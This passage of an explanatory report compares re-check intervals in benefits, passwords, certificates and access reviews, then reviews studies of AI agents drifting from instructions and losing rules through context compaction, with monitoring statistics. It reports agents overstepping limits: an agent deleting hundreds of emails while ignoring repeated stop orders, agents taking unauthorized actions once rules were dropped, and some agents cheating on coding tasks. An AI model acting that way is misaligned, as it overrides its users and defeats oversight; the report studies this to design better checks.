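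It is less clear how many of the households that stayed away for a year still qualified. Based on wage records, 85 percent were under the program's main income limit, and 58 percent had no wages. Those records leave out other income, such as Social Security, so some of these households would have failed a full eligibility test. Homonoff and Somerville cite a 2019 estimate by Gray that about half of the households that leave SNAP for more than a month still qualify.

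The best evidence comes from the interview dates. The office assigned them by working down a list, so whether a household's date was early or late was close to random. Households with the last date of the month were 10.6 percentage points less likely to recertify than those with the first, a fall of 22 percent relative to the average. If recertification removed only ineligible households, the date would have made no difference.

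People missed their first interview about equally often whatever the date, but those with an early date had weeks to reschedule rather than days. The date mattered less for households that had signed up for text messages. This is consistent with people forgetting or never knowing about the interview, although households that sign up for texts may differ in other ways.

The households that lost benefits because of a late date were as needy as the average household, so one defense of tedious paperwork, that it discourages the people who need help least, doesn't hold here. These households lost an average of $558 over the next year (confidence interval $169 to $948), but losses varied widely. About three-quarters were soon back, and some of those lost as little as $35. The rest stayed off for at least a year, which could cost a single person $2,300. *SNAP Experiences Summary* (2025) cites research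 linking the loss of benefits to hunger and worse health.

Wrong removals also cost the office money, because a returning household has to make a full new application. An estimate from six other states put the extra cost at $80 per household, and California's costs are much higher than theirs.

The evidence so far concerns the deadline for recertifying rather than the interval between recertifications. Homonoff and Somerville cite earlier studies in which shorter intervals were associated with lower enrollment, and some arithmetic suggests why. Of the households that either recertified or returned within 90 days, a third had lost benefits temporarily. If every renewal carried that risk independently, an eligible household's chance of at least one lapse in a year would be 33 percent with yearly renewals and 56 percent with renewals every six months. The real increase would probably be smaller,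 because a household that forgets once is more likely to forget again.

A program can also reduce wrong removals without checking less often. Homonoff suggested to the American Economic Association that offices could continue benefits for a month after a missed deadline, or give everyone thirty days after the interview to finish the paperwork. The equivalent for an agent would be a short grace period in which an expired grant still covers routine work while its owner gets a reminder.

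### Medicaid renewals every six months

Medicaid, the American public health insurance program for people with low incomes, will soon re-check many adults' eligibility every six months instead of once a year. A 2025 law requires the shorter interval for most adults who qualify through the program's expansion, starting with renewals due from January 1, 2027, according to a letter to states from the federal agency that runs the program, CMS (2026). There were nearly 20 million of these adults last year, according to ABC News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026).

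The Congressional Budget Office expects the more frequent checks to leave 700,000 more people uninsured in 2034, according to Georgetown CCF's *New CBO Health Coverage Estimates of Budget Reconciliation Law* (2025). That equals about 3.5 percent of last year's expansion group. The estimate does not account for overlap with the rest of the law, including a new work requirement expected to leave another 5.3 million uninsured. It is also not an error rate, because some of the 700,000 would no longer qualify, and some people who wrongly lose Medicaid will find other insurance and won't be counted.

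State forecasts also point to the work requirement. CHBRP's *Timeline of H.R.1 and State Budget Impacts on Medi-Cal* (2026) projects that 1.3 million Californians will lose coverage under the law by 2029–30, 1.1 million of them because of the work requirement. Six-month renewals and all other causes together account for the remaining 200,000.

How much six-month renewals burden Medicaid enrollees will depend largely on how many renewals states can complete without them. According to Georgetown CCF's *CMS Releases Guidance on 6-Month Medicaid Renewals for Expansion Adults* (2026), states must first try to confirm eligibility from data they already hold. People whose wage records are enough to confirm it may never notice that the interval has halved, but those with irregular or unrecorded income will face the paperwork twice as often.

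The automation could also fail. In the Associated Press story carried by ABC News, an executive at a contractor warned that some states are vulnerable because their computer systems are decades old or their plans are out of date. SNAP has already had trouble with the same law's new work rules. The number of people using SNAP fell by 14 percent nationally between June 2025 and August 2026, and by about half in Arizona, where officials blamed the state's difficulty in applying the rules.

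It will be hard to tell how much harm the shorter interval does by itself, because the work requirement starts at the same time. States may put off removing people under the work requirement until July 2027, but that delay does little to separate the two effects. Someone who renews in January 2027 won't face the first extra renewal until July, when the delay ends.

### Passwords

For decades, organizations made people change their passwords on a schedule to lock out any intruder who had stolen one unnoticed. In *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010) ran what they describe as the first large study of whether this works. They used accounts at the University of North Carolina, which required a new password every three months and suspended any account whose owner didn't comply. They obtained 51,141 scrambled passwords from 10,374 closed accounts, with 4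 to 15 passwords per account in the order the owner had chosen them, and recovered enough to study 7,752 accounts.

The researchers then simulated an intruder who knows an old password and tries to guess a later one. Their program made small changes to the old password, such as turning "tar!heel1" into "tar!heel2", replacing a letter with a similar-looking symbol, or moving a block of digits to the front. They used four-fifths of the accounts to train the program on which changes to try first, and tested it on the remaining fifth.

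An intruder with unlimited guesses, such as one holding a stolen encrypted file, would have found the later password for 41 percent of accounts, taking less than three seconds each on average. A login page that locks after a few mistakes is a better defense, but five guesses would still have been enough for 13 percent of accounts and ten for 18 percent.

The 41 percent applies only to accounts where the researchers had recovered at least one usable password. If the intruder would have failed on all the others, the share across the whole set would be about 31 percent. The forced change also kept this intruder out of most accounts. In the inspection formula's terms, its sensitivity was about 59 percent against unlimited guesses and 87 percent against five guesses.

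A shorter interval would not fix this, because the failures cluster in the same accounts. When an account's owner had already made one predictable change, the program found a later password 63 percent of the time. Someone who changes "heel1" to "heel2" in April will probably change it to "heel3" in July, and requiring monthly changes would only move that change to May.

Choosing a strong password didn't reliably prevent this. The program succeeded on 54 percent of accounts in the fifth with the weakest passwords, 22 percent in the next-weakest fifth, and 40 to 44 percent in each of the three strongest fifths. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who had worked hard to invent one good password were unwilling to do it again three months later.

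The study could not test whether expiry makes people choose weaker passwords to begin with, because it had no comparison group of accounts without forced changes. *NIST Special Publication 800-63*, a set of answers to common questions from the US standards agency NIST, states that people do choose weaker passwords when they expect to change them soon, and that small, predictable changes create a false sense of security.

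NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) forbids organizations from requiring periodic password changes, which NIST's earlier rule only discouraged. The wording changed from "should not" to "shall not". Organizations must still force a change when there is evidence that someone has stolen the password, so NIST has replaced a scheduled re-check with one triggered by an event.

The same guidelines keep another, far more frequent scheduled check. Users must log in again after a set time, even if they have been active throughout. The recommended limit is 30 days for the least sensitive services and 24 hours for the middle level, while the most sensitive have a mandatory limit of 12 hours. Logging in again takes a few seconds with a password or device the person already has, whereas a forced password change requires a new password, and people save effort by choosing a weak one.

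Even a quick check can fail if people can pass it without thinking. NIST describes "authentication fatigue" attacks, in which an intruder trying to log in sends the account's owner repeated approval requests until the owner accepts one to make them stop. NIST no longer allows login systems in which the owner only has to compare two codes and tap to approve. The owner must now transfer a code from one device to the other, which is hard to do absentmindedly. NIST also recommends limiting the number of requests.

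### Web certificates

While NIST was abandoning scheduled password changes, the companies behind web certificates were making their scheduled checks much more frequent. A certificate is a file that lets a browser confirm that it has reached the real owner of a web address. Before issuing one, a company checks that the applicant controls the address. Browsers then accept the certificate until it expires.

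In April 2025, the CA/Browser Forum, an industry body, voted to cut the maximum lifetime of these certificates from 398 days to 47. *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records that 25 certificate issuers voted in favor and 5 abstained, and that all four browser makers that voted (Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla) supported it. According to the certificate company DigiCert, the limit fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029.

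The ballot's main argument is that a certificate is accurate when it is issued, but the longer it lasts, the more likely the facts are to have changed. The web address may have a new owner, or someone else may have obtained the certificate's secret key. If either happens at a random point in the certificate's life and nobody cancels the certificate, it stays valid for another 199 days on average under the old limit and about 24 days under the new one.

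Issuers can also base a new certificate on an old check of who controls the address. The ballot cuts the maximum age of that check from 398 days to 10. Under the old rules, a browser could trust a certificate nearly 800 days after anyone had last checked who controlled the address. By 2029 the longest gap will be 57 days.

Issuers can cancel a certificate as soon as something goes wrong instead of waiting for it to expire, and in some circumstances they already have to do so within 24 hours. The ballot argues that cancellation is too unreliable to depend on because several parties have to act. Someone has to notice the problem, the issuer has to cancel the certificate, and the browser has to look up the cancellation, and that lookup is slow and sometimes fails. A browser needs only its clock to tell that a certificate has expired. The ballot also argues that short lifetimes limit the damage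 when an issuer makes a mistake and make it easier to replace weak cryptography quickly.

None of this explains why the limit should be 47 days instead of 30 or 90, and the ballot contains no calculation of the best interval. The ballot acknowledges that not every effect on the many organizations involved could be foreseen. It lowers the limit in steps partly so that the industry can change course.

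A 47-day limit means renewing each certificate about eight times a year, which is a lot of work by hand. UW–Madison's *SSL/TLS Certificate* urges staff who still renew manually to switch to ACME, a protocol that lets software request and install certificates. SiliconANGLE's *Security certificate lifespans to be reduced to 47 days by 2029* (2025) lists more automation among the aims of the change, though the ballot describes it as a side benefit. Either way, the industry is relying on automation to make the short interval manageable and also using the interval to push website owners to automate.

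### Access reviews and permission prompts

Many companies periodically send managers a list of who can use which systems and ask them to keep or remove each entry. These *access reviews* are the closest case here to re-checking agents' authorizations, but it is hard to find good independent figures on how much access reviewers remove or how often they approve a whole list at once.

A removal rate would be hard to interpret anyway. Suppose 50 of 1,000 grants are out of date. A careless reviewer who catches 20 percent of them removes 10. A careful reviewer who catches 80 percent would also remove 10 if only 12 or 13 of the 1,000 were out of date. To tell the difference, a company could add some grants it knows are out of date and count how many the reviewer finds. It could also count how many removed grants someone has to restore within 90 days, the measure that exposed wrong removals in San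 Francisco.

The kind of error that inattention causes depends on what happens when nobody responds. A SNAP household that does nothing loses its benefits, so inattention causes wrong removals. If a manager does nothing and the company leaves everything in place, inattention causes missed problems. A manager who is in doubt also has little reason to remove anything, because a wrong removal brings a complaint from a colleague the same week, while a wrong approval may never be noticed.

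Personal computers use prompts to re-check permissions with the person who gave them. Some apps, such as those for video calls, need permission to record everything on the screen. In 2024, users of test versions of Apple's macOS Sequoia had to confirm this permission every week for each app. After complaints, Apple made the prompts monthly before the public release, which cut them from 52 a year to 12 for each app.

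Under the inspection formula, moving from weekly to monthly prompts, an interval about 4.3 times as long, makes sense if each prompt is roughly 19 times as burdensome as the weekly interval implied. It could also make sense if people read monthly prompts more carefully than weekly ones. Apple does not appear to have published figures on how many people withdraw the permission at either interval. The change is therefore evidence of how much interruption users will tolerate, but it provides little evidence of how much unwanted recording the prompts prevent.

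### Whether automation explains the difference

The table compares the cases by who does the work and what happens when a check removes something it should have kept.

| Case | Interval | Who does the work | Cost of a wrong removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food assistance in San Francisco | 12 months | Household and caseworker | From about $35 to a year's benefits |
| Medicaid expansion, from 2027 | 6 months | State computers, then the enrollee if needed | Health insurance |
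| Password change in North Carolina | 3 months | User | A suspended account |
| Timed login | 12 hours to 30 days | User | A few seconds to log in again |
| Web certificate | 200 days, falling to 47 | Website owner or the owner's software | A website that browsers warn people not to visit |
| Company access review | Varies | Manager | An employee locked out until someone restores access |
| Screen-recording prompt | 1 month | User | A few clicks, or an interrupted call |

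At first sight, these cases suggest that only automated re-checks can be frequent. Certificate renewal intervals are getting shorter as software takes over the work, while NIST has banned scheduled password changes, which people have to make themselves. Food assistance also fits this pattern, since much of the harm came from people missing appointments.

Timed logins don't fit a simple split between manual and automated checks, because people do them by hand every day and NIST kept them in the same document that banned scheduled password changes. This suggests that the effort each check takes matters more than whether a person or a machine does it. Automation would then help mainly by reducing that effort to almost nothing.

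The checks also differ in how easily software can do them. Software can directly test whether an applicant controls a web address, but no single database holds the information on income and living arrangements that determines whether a household still qualifies for SNAP. Likewise, a program could check every hour whether the assistant's model or tools had changed, but it could not check whether the office move was over.

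Another possible explanation is who chooses the interval and who does the extra work. Certificate issuers and browser makers voted for 47 days, but website owners, who had no separate vote, will do most of that work. Website owners can at least buy or install software to handle renewals, while a family on food assistance can't automate the county's interview. The certificate schedule is also too new to count as a success. Only the first cut has taken effect, so nobody yet knows how many websites will go down at 47 days because their automated renewal failed.

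Medicaid may be the best case for separating these explanations. Everyone in the expansion group will have the same interval between checks and face the same consequences from a wrong removal, but some will be renewed automatically from records while others will have to submit paperwork. Comparing these two groups directly would be misleading, because people with steady wages are easier to verify from records and probably less likely to miss a deadline. It would be somewhat better to compare states that automate many renewals with states that automate few.

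A company could test the question more directly on its own agents. It could randomly assign each grant to monthly or quarterly re-checks and, separately, to a person or a program. Each of the four groups would include some deliberately outdated grants. The company would need about 80 of these per group to have a good chance of detecting a drop from 80 to 60 percent in the share caught between two groups. The person and the program should get the same information and answer the same question, since otherwise the company would again be comparing two different checks.

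## Experiments on how fast agents drift from their instructions

Since 2025, several research groups have measured how agents change as they work. Most give an agent an instruction at the start and count how often the agent still follows it later. A company that re-checks its agents every 30 days assumes instead that they change with elapsed time.

Experiments on instruction drift matter for standing authorizations because the limits on a grant, such as "email suppliers only about the office move", may exist only as text that the model reads, and an agent that stops following that text still has its access.

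### Goal drift in a trading simulation

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, the operator's instructions at the top of the model's input, set a goal such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. The researchers then showed the agent emails and news articles in favor of the opposite goal, maximizing profit. They measured *goal drift*, an agent's departure from its original goal over time, by how much less the agent invested in stocks that suited that goal than it did without the pressure.

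All four models drifted when the system prompt merely stated the goal. They drifted much less when it added that this was their only goal and that they should ignore the other goal.

In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit for up to 64 simulated quarters and then switch back to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right stocks in all 240 runs, even after more than 90,000 tokens, though it sometimes failed to sell a few of its old holdings.

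Arike and colleagues tested whether distance from the instructions was enough to cause drift. They replaced the profit phase with one long message that repeated a single token, which kept the instructions just as far back. Drift fell sharply in nearly every case. When they filled the phase instead with examples of the agent answering in random strings, drift rose with the number of examples. This suggests that agents copy their own recent behavior, but most of the correlations supporting that explanation were not statistically significant.

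An agent that copies its own past behavior might also copy another agent's. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading test with newer models, which showed almost no drift over 30 quarters of pressure. Each model then took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had run for 30 quarters, and could see the record of GPT-4o mini's drifting decisions. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B generally drifted further. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal, and only GPT-5.1 did so in a longer test where the goal changed.

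In a simulated emergency room where agents ranked patients, most models recovered from inherited drift. The trading results come from only ten runs per model, and the main takeover test used a single GPT-4o mini history. The study shows that agents can inherit drift, but not how often they would in ordinary work.

Menon and colleagues also rewrote the system prompt after 15 quarters to set the opposite goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently pursued the old goal, while the version of Sonnet that reasons before answering usually switched. A manager who narrows an assistant's instructions halfway through a job should therefore check that its behavior has changed, or restart it with an empty history. The same applies when a new model takes over an old one's records, because testing the new model with an empty history would miss any drift it inherits from them.

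### Prohibitions in long conversations

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested specific rules instead of one broad goal. The agent had to find out why a web application had failed. On the second turn (a turn is one message from the user and the agent's reply), it read a policy file with eight rules. Three required something in every reply, such as an incident number, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. The user kept asking the agent to continue, then requested a long report at turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25. A program checked the report against the rules.

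The study covered 4,416 trials on 12 models, with about 30 trials for each combination of model, turn and condition. Gamage recorded results on individual rules for four of the models. The table shows how often those models' reports obeyed the ban on bullet points.

| Turn | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen 3.5 | Nemotron 120B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73% | 60% | 77% | 100% |
| 10 | 53% | 37% | 43% | 100% |
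| 13 | 37% | 30% | 43% | 100% |
| 16 | 33% | 27% | 60% | 100% |
| 20 | 27% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| 25 | 20% | 10% | 63% | 100% |

Mistral included the incident number in every report while its compliance with the ban fell from 73 to 20 percent. A supervisor who checked only for the incident number would have missed the decline. Gemma showed no such decline, and Gamage could not establish why.

The ban on bullet points was the extreme case. Mistral also got worse at avoiding code blocks, but it obeyed the other three bans at least 87 percent of the time at every turn. Qwen left out a required closing tag in more than half of its reports at every turn, so requirements were not always safer than bans. All eight rules concerned formatting, which a program can check reliably. Gamage expects a ban on revealing passwords to decay in the same way but did not test one.

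Gamage defines the *safe turn depth* as the turn at which obedience to a rule crosses 50 percent, and estimates it by drawing a straight line between the nearest tested turns. For Mistral, obedience was 53 percent at turn 10 and 37 percent at turn 13:

safe turn depth = 10 + 3 × (53 − 50) / (53 − 37) ≈ 10.6 turns

The figure for Qwen is 7.1 turns. Both figures are uncertain, with confidence intervals of 5.0 to 16.7 turns for Mistral and 5.0 to 10.5 for Qwen. The term "safe" is also too generous, because at that point the model breaks the rule half the time. Mistral broke it in 27 percent of reports even at turn 5, the earliest turn tested, so a company that could accept only 10 percent would need a limit before turn 5, and these data can't show where.

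Gamage recommends repeating the rules before the safe turn depth, at least every 7 turns for Qwen and every 10 for Mistral, and says this restores obedience. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test repetition, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

The experiment also compared turns with tokens as a measure of an agent's progress. In some trials, the agent had descriptions of 20 extra tools, which added about 10,000 tokens. When Gamage's statistical analysis included both measures, only the number of tokens predicted failures. Mistral's safe turn depth corresponds to about 15,000 tokens.

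But the content of the text mattered as well as its length. Gamage tested this in Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B by replacing the tool descriptions with slightly longer ones on a neutral subject. By Gamage's estimate, length explained 38 percent of the extra failures in Gemini and none of them in Llama. With the original extra tools, Qwen obeyed the ban on bullet points in only 10 percent of reports at turn 5. Giving an agent new tools can therefore make it less likely to follow old instructions, as well as letting it do more.

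*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes further evidence against relying on a token count. In Vending-Bench, agents run a simulated vending-machine business, sometimes for more than 20 million tokens. Every model had some runs that collapsed, and the collapses had no clear link to how full the model's context was.

### Losing an instruction through compaction

Gamage's conversations reached at most about 35,000 tokens, so the policy file was always in the history. In longer jobs it may not be, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. As an agent's history approaches a set limit, the software usually performs *context compaction*, in which a model replaces the older history with a short summary. The agent no longer sees anything the summary left out.

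In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, blamed compaction for the loss of much of her email. In posts that Willison (2026) quotes on a blog, she says she asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to." This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent "lost my original instruction."

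A screenshot shows a Meta AI director asking her OpenClaw agent at 6:00 PM what it was doing, then telling it at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 to stop while it kept deleting her emails. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

Yue's explanation may be incomplete. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find, but might have missed something. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored her new messages. But *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes a laboratory test in which an agent with a similar instruction waited for approval until a compaction dropped the instruction. When the user then asked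 it to continue, it deleted 10 emails.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured the effect across seven models and nine tasks. Each task stated a rule early on, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later made a request that would break it. The study ran 1,323 episodes, 27 for each model in each condition. The table shows how often the models carried out the prohibited request.

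| Model | No rule given | Rule in full history | After one compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% |

Chen then checked whether the summaries had kept the rule. In 405 compacted histories from five of the models, agents never broke the rule when the summary kept it, but broke it 38 percent of the time when the summary left it out. Models that write better summaries might also be more obedient, which would explain the difference, so Chen gave some agents summaries written by other models. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 53 percent of runs with DeepSeek's summaries, compared with 7 percent with its own. In another test, GLM-5.1 broke the rule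 60 percent of the time with a summary that left it out, and never after Chen put the rule back in.

Decay also depended on where the rule appeared. Rules in the system message did not decay, because compaction does not change that message. When the same rules came in a user's message, as Yue's did, violations rose by 50 percentage points after compaction. They rose by 45 points for rules in the agent's stored memory and 33 points for rules in a tool's output.

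Violations rose by 50 points for company-specific rules, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for bans on actions that models tend to refuse anyway, such as revealing a customer's social security number. The limits on a standing authorization are often company-specific. For example, a model wouldn't know that it may email suppliers only about an office move unless it had been told.

Chen's remedy is to *pin* the rule, meaning the software copies it word for word into the history after every compaction. This reduced violations to 0 percent in all seven models and added about 47 tokens. In a separate test on three models, agents with pinned rules still completed 99 percent of permitted actions. Pinning only works for rules that someone can state explicitly, and it preserves outdated rules as well as current ones.

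The 30 percent violation rate is specific to Chen's setup, which used deliberately short summaries. When Chen cut the maximum summary length from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88 to 23 percent.

A lost rule does no harm if the agent has no way to break it. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran 1,800 simulations with five models and deliberately removed the limits from some summaries. In the main experiment, when a forbidden action was available, agents took unauthorized actions in 55 percent of runs with the limits missing and 9 percent with the limits in view. When no forbidden action was available, they took none, with or without the limits. Urgency, such as an approaching deadline, made little difference overall.

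A follow-up experiment used four tasks that had already produced many violations. Agents took unauthorized actions in 87 percent of runs when the summary produced by compaction omitted the limits, and in none when it kept them. Withdrawing access that a job doesn't need, or blocking forbidden actions with software outside the model, gives protection even when the summary omits the limits.

### How often summaries lose rules in longer work

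Ying and colleagues removed the limits on purpose, so their rates measure what can happen after a limit is lost, not how often limits are lost. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, counted how often limits were lost while agents spent up to six hours rebuilding existing programs from scratch. The task had three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation.

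The first summary left out an average of 0.9 of the three rules, and the tenth left out 1.9, even though the software instructed the models to keep the user's constraints. Each summary draws on the previous one, so a rule missing from one summary has no obvious way to reappear in later ones. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.7 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 dropped 1.8, and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.5.

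*The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) reports a steeper decline for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model retained 53 percent of safety rules after one compaction and 10 percent after five, again despite a request to keep them. Later compactions removed a smaller share of the remaining rules, on average, than the first. At the first compaction's rate of loss, about 4 percent would have remained after five.

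Salle and colleagues also examined 44 coding sessions with real users, which contained 269 instructions from before a compaction. The summaries that followed kept 81 percent of them. They lost 6 percent of the instructions about what to build, but 37 percent of those about what to leave alone. These figures depend on an AI judge, and a second judge put the total loss at 24.5 percent instead of 19.

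An agent's work may stay just as good after it loses a rule, so a manager who checks only the finished work could easily miss the loss. Compacting more often did not measurably lower the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, probably because they could recover most of what they needed from their own files.

The study does not show that losing rules made agents misbehave. Some agents cheated on the programming tasks, but they started before the first compaction. The evidence that a lost rule causes violations comes from the shorter, more artificial tests by Chen and by Ying and colleagues.

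### A new model under the same instructions

An agent's behavior can also change when its operator replaces the model. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, gave three models the same role description, memories and rules. In 5,760 runs across 12 regulated fields, each agent had to choose what to do in a workplace scenario and then faced a challenge to its choice.

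With these instructions, Gemma 4 31B followed the rules in 97.1 percent of runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 94.5 percent and GLM-5.3-Flash in 93.8 percent. Replacing Gemma with GLM would lower compliance by only 3.3 points but more than double the violation rate, from 2.9 to 6.2 percent. Switching between DeepSeek and GLM would change compliance by 0.7 points, about as much as it changes when the same model is tested twice.

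The role description and memories raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points but had no clear effect on the other two models. A company that has refined its instructions on one model can't assume they will work on the next. Kang and colleagues also tried telling the agent that its model had changed and that it should stick to its principles, but this had no clear effect on any of the three models.

Asking the agents about their commitment before the scenario revealed nothing, because every model professed strong commitment to the rules in every run. But in Arike and colleagues' trading simulation, what agents said about their goals closely matched their drift. The timing may explain the difference, since Arike and colleagues asked at the end of the simulation, after the agents had acted.

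Kang and colleagues compared models from different developers, so their results are weak evidence about the effect of an upgrade from one version to the next. A provider may also change a model without changing its name. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a test of how strongly GPT-4o's evaluations influenced an agent's preferences. Eight runs in May 2026 found a strong influence and eight in June found none, although all sixteen used the same dated version of GPT-4o.

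The paper concludes that a silent update to the model is the only plausible explanation. But a fault in the surrounding software could also have produced exactly zero eight times, although the researchers checked that the procedure and the model's address were the same. If the model did change, a company that re-checked its agents only when the version name changed would have missed it. A short scheduled test could catch such a change if it included enough runs to distinguish the change from ordinary variation.

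### Counting tokens and events instead of days

These experiments give little reason to measure an agent's drift in days. An idle agent's history doesn't change between Monday and Friday, and neither does its model unless someone updates it. A busy agent can compact its context several times in an afternoon. Yue's agent ignored three orders to stop within three minutes, so even an hourly re-check would probably have come too late.

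Suppose an agent's software compacts the agent's history after every 160,000 new tokens. An agent that adds 1.6 million tokens a day goes through about 70 compactions a week, so a weekly re-check would be far too rare. An agent that adds 16,000 tokens a day reaches its first compaction after ten days, so its first weekly re-check would come before any compaction had happened.

Tokens matter here mainly because they determine when compaction happens, and the threshold depends on the software's settings. In Salle and colleagues' experiments, GPT models compacted their histories 15 to 28 times per run with a limit of 160,000 tokens, and 0.7 to 2 times on average with a limit of 380,000. Counting compactions directly is therefore better than counting tokens.

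Compaction is a good event to trigger a re-check because the software can always detect it. Before the agent acts again, a program can compare the summary with a stored list of the grant's limits and restore any that are missing. If each compaction has a 19 percent chance of losing an important instruction, and each loss does $50 of harm, a check that always catches the loss is worth up to $9.50. An automatic comparison should cost far less. At these figures, a $5 check by a person would also be worthwhile, but a person doing ten a day for every agent would probably stop reading carefully.

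Other events, such as a new model, new tools, rewritten instructions or taking over another agent's work, call for a test of the agent's behavior, because it may ignore an instruction that is still in its history. Between events, the rules could be repeated after a set number of tokens, but that number would have to come from tests of the particular model. Mistral would need reminders well before 15,000 tokens, whereas Gemma needed none in Gamage's tests.

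The best available models are newer than the ones in these experiments and may keep to their instructions better. Menon and colleagues found that newer models did better in the basic trading test, and Salle and colleagues found an improvement from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.4. A company would therefore need to repeat its measurements with each new model.

Changes outside the agent, such as the end of the office move, still follow the calendar, however much text the assistant has processed.

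## Noise when an agent is tested repeatedly

A company can re-check an agent by giving it test tasks and counting how often it breaks a rule. The count varies by chance, as blood pressure readings do, but the company can choose how many times to run the test.

### Why the same agent gives different results

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely token. Even at temperature 0, where it should always pick the most likely token, two runs can differ because servers process many requests at once and round their arithmetic slightly differently each time.

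An agent reads its own earlier text before each step, so one different word can lead to a different command and a different outcome. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, describe two runs at temperature 0 in which an agent had to fix a fault in Django, a software package for building websites. The runs were identical for 93 tokens, then the model wrote "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, the agent searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place. In the second, it searched a whole folder and succeeded.

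### The error in a failure rate

Suppose an agent breaks a rule with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent. The failure rate measured over n runs will typically miss the true rate by about one standard error:

standard error = √[p(1 − p)/n]

If an agent breaks the rule in 2 percent of runs, a test of 50 runs has a standard error of 2 percentage points, as large as the rate itself. The agent will have no violations in 36 percent of such tests. A company that sees no violations in 50 runs can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above about 6 percent.

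Suppose the company raises an alarm at 4 or more violations in 50 runs, and the agent averages 1. Then 1.8 percent of tests produce a false alarm, which is about 0.9 false alarms a year with weekly tests and 6.5 with daily ones. If the true violation rate rises to 10 percent, a single test has a 75 percent chance of detecting the change.

The company could instead combine its 50 daily runs into one test of 500 runs every ten days. The standard error falls to 0.6 percentage points, so the company can set the alarm at 20 violations, twice the expected number. False alarms drop to about one every nine years, and a test is almost certain to catch a rise to 10 percent. But the agent will have been breaking the rule at the higher rate for five days on average before the next test.

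### Adding up results over time

A *cumulative-sum test* makes use of each day's runs immediately and also remembers the earlier ones. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) traces the method to a 1954 paper by Page. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) gives a form of it that suits this example:

new total = max(0, old total + today's violations − μ₀ − K)

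Here μ₀ is the normal number of violations and K is an allowance for noise. The alarm goes off when the total reaches a threshold, h.

The agent normally has 1 violation in its 50 daily runs, and would have 5 if its rate rose to 10 percent. With K set to 2, the company subtracts 3, which is halfway between 1 and 5, from each day's count before adding it to the total. The total then tends to fall by 2 a day if the agent hasn't changed and rise by 2 a day if it has. With a threshold of 4, one unlucky day with 4 violations adds only 1 to the total, and the next ordinary day cancels it. Three days in a row with 5, 4 and 4 violations raise the total from 0 to 2, 3 and then 4, which sets off the alarm.

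The total never goes below zero. *Sequential Change Point Detection for PSK Modulation Switching* (2026) explains that it could otherwise be far below zero when the change came and would have to climb back first. A year of good behavior would then delay the alarm.

The table compares the four schedules. It assumes that the change happens at a random moment and that the runs take no time.

| Schedule | Runs per week | False alarms per year | Average days to notice a rise to 10% | Average days to notice a rise to 4% |
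|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 runs weekly, alarm at 4 | 50 | 0.9 | 5.8 | 47 |
| 50 runs daily, alarm at 4 | 350 | 6.5 | 0.8 | 7 |
| 500 runs every ten days, alarm at 20 | 350 | 0.1 | 5.0 | 14 |
| 50 runs daily, cumulative sum | 350 | 0.03 | 2.1 | 97 |

For the larger rise, the cumulative sum is better than the ten-day test on both counts, with the same number of runs. Raising the threshold h from 3 to 4 lengthens the average time between false alarms from about 5 years to about 32, and adds only half a day to detection. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) proves more generally that the time between false alarms grows at least exponentially with the threshold. The detection delay grows roughly in proportion to the threshold.

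The last column shows that this test is slow to catch a doubling of the violation rate. At a rate of 4 percent the agent has 2 violations a day, still fewer than the 3 that the company subtracts, so the total keeps returning to zero. To catch a doubling sooner, the company could subtract 1.5 a day and raise the threshold to keep false alarms rare. It therefore has to decide what size of change matters before it sets up the test, or keep two totals with different settings.

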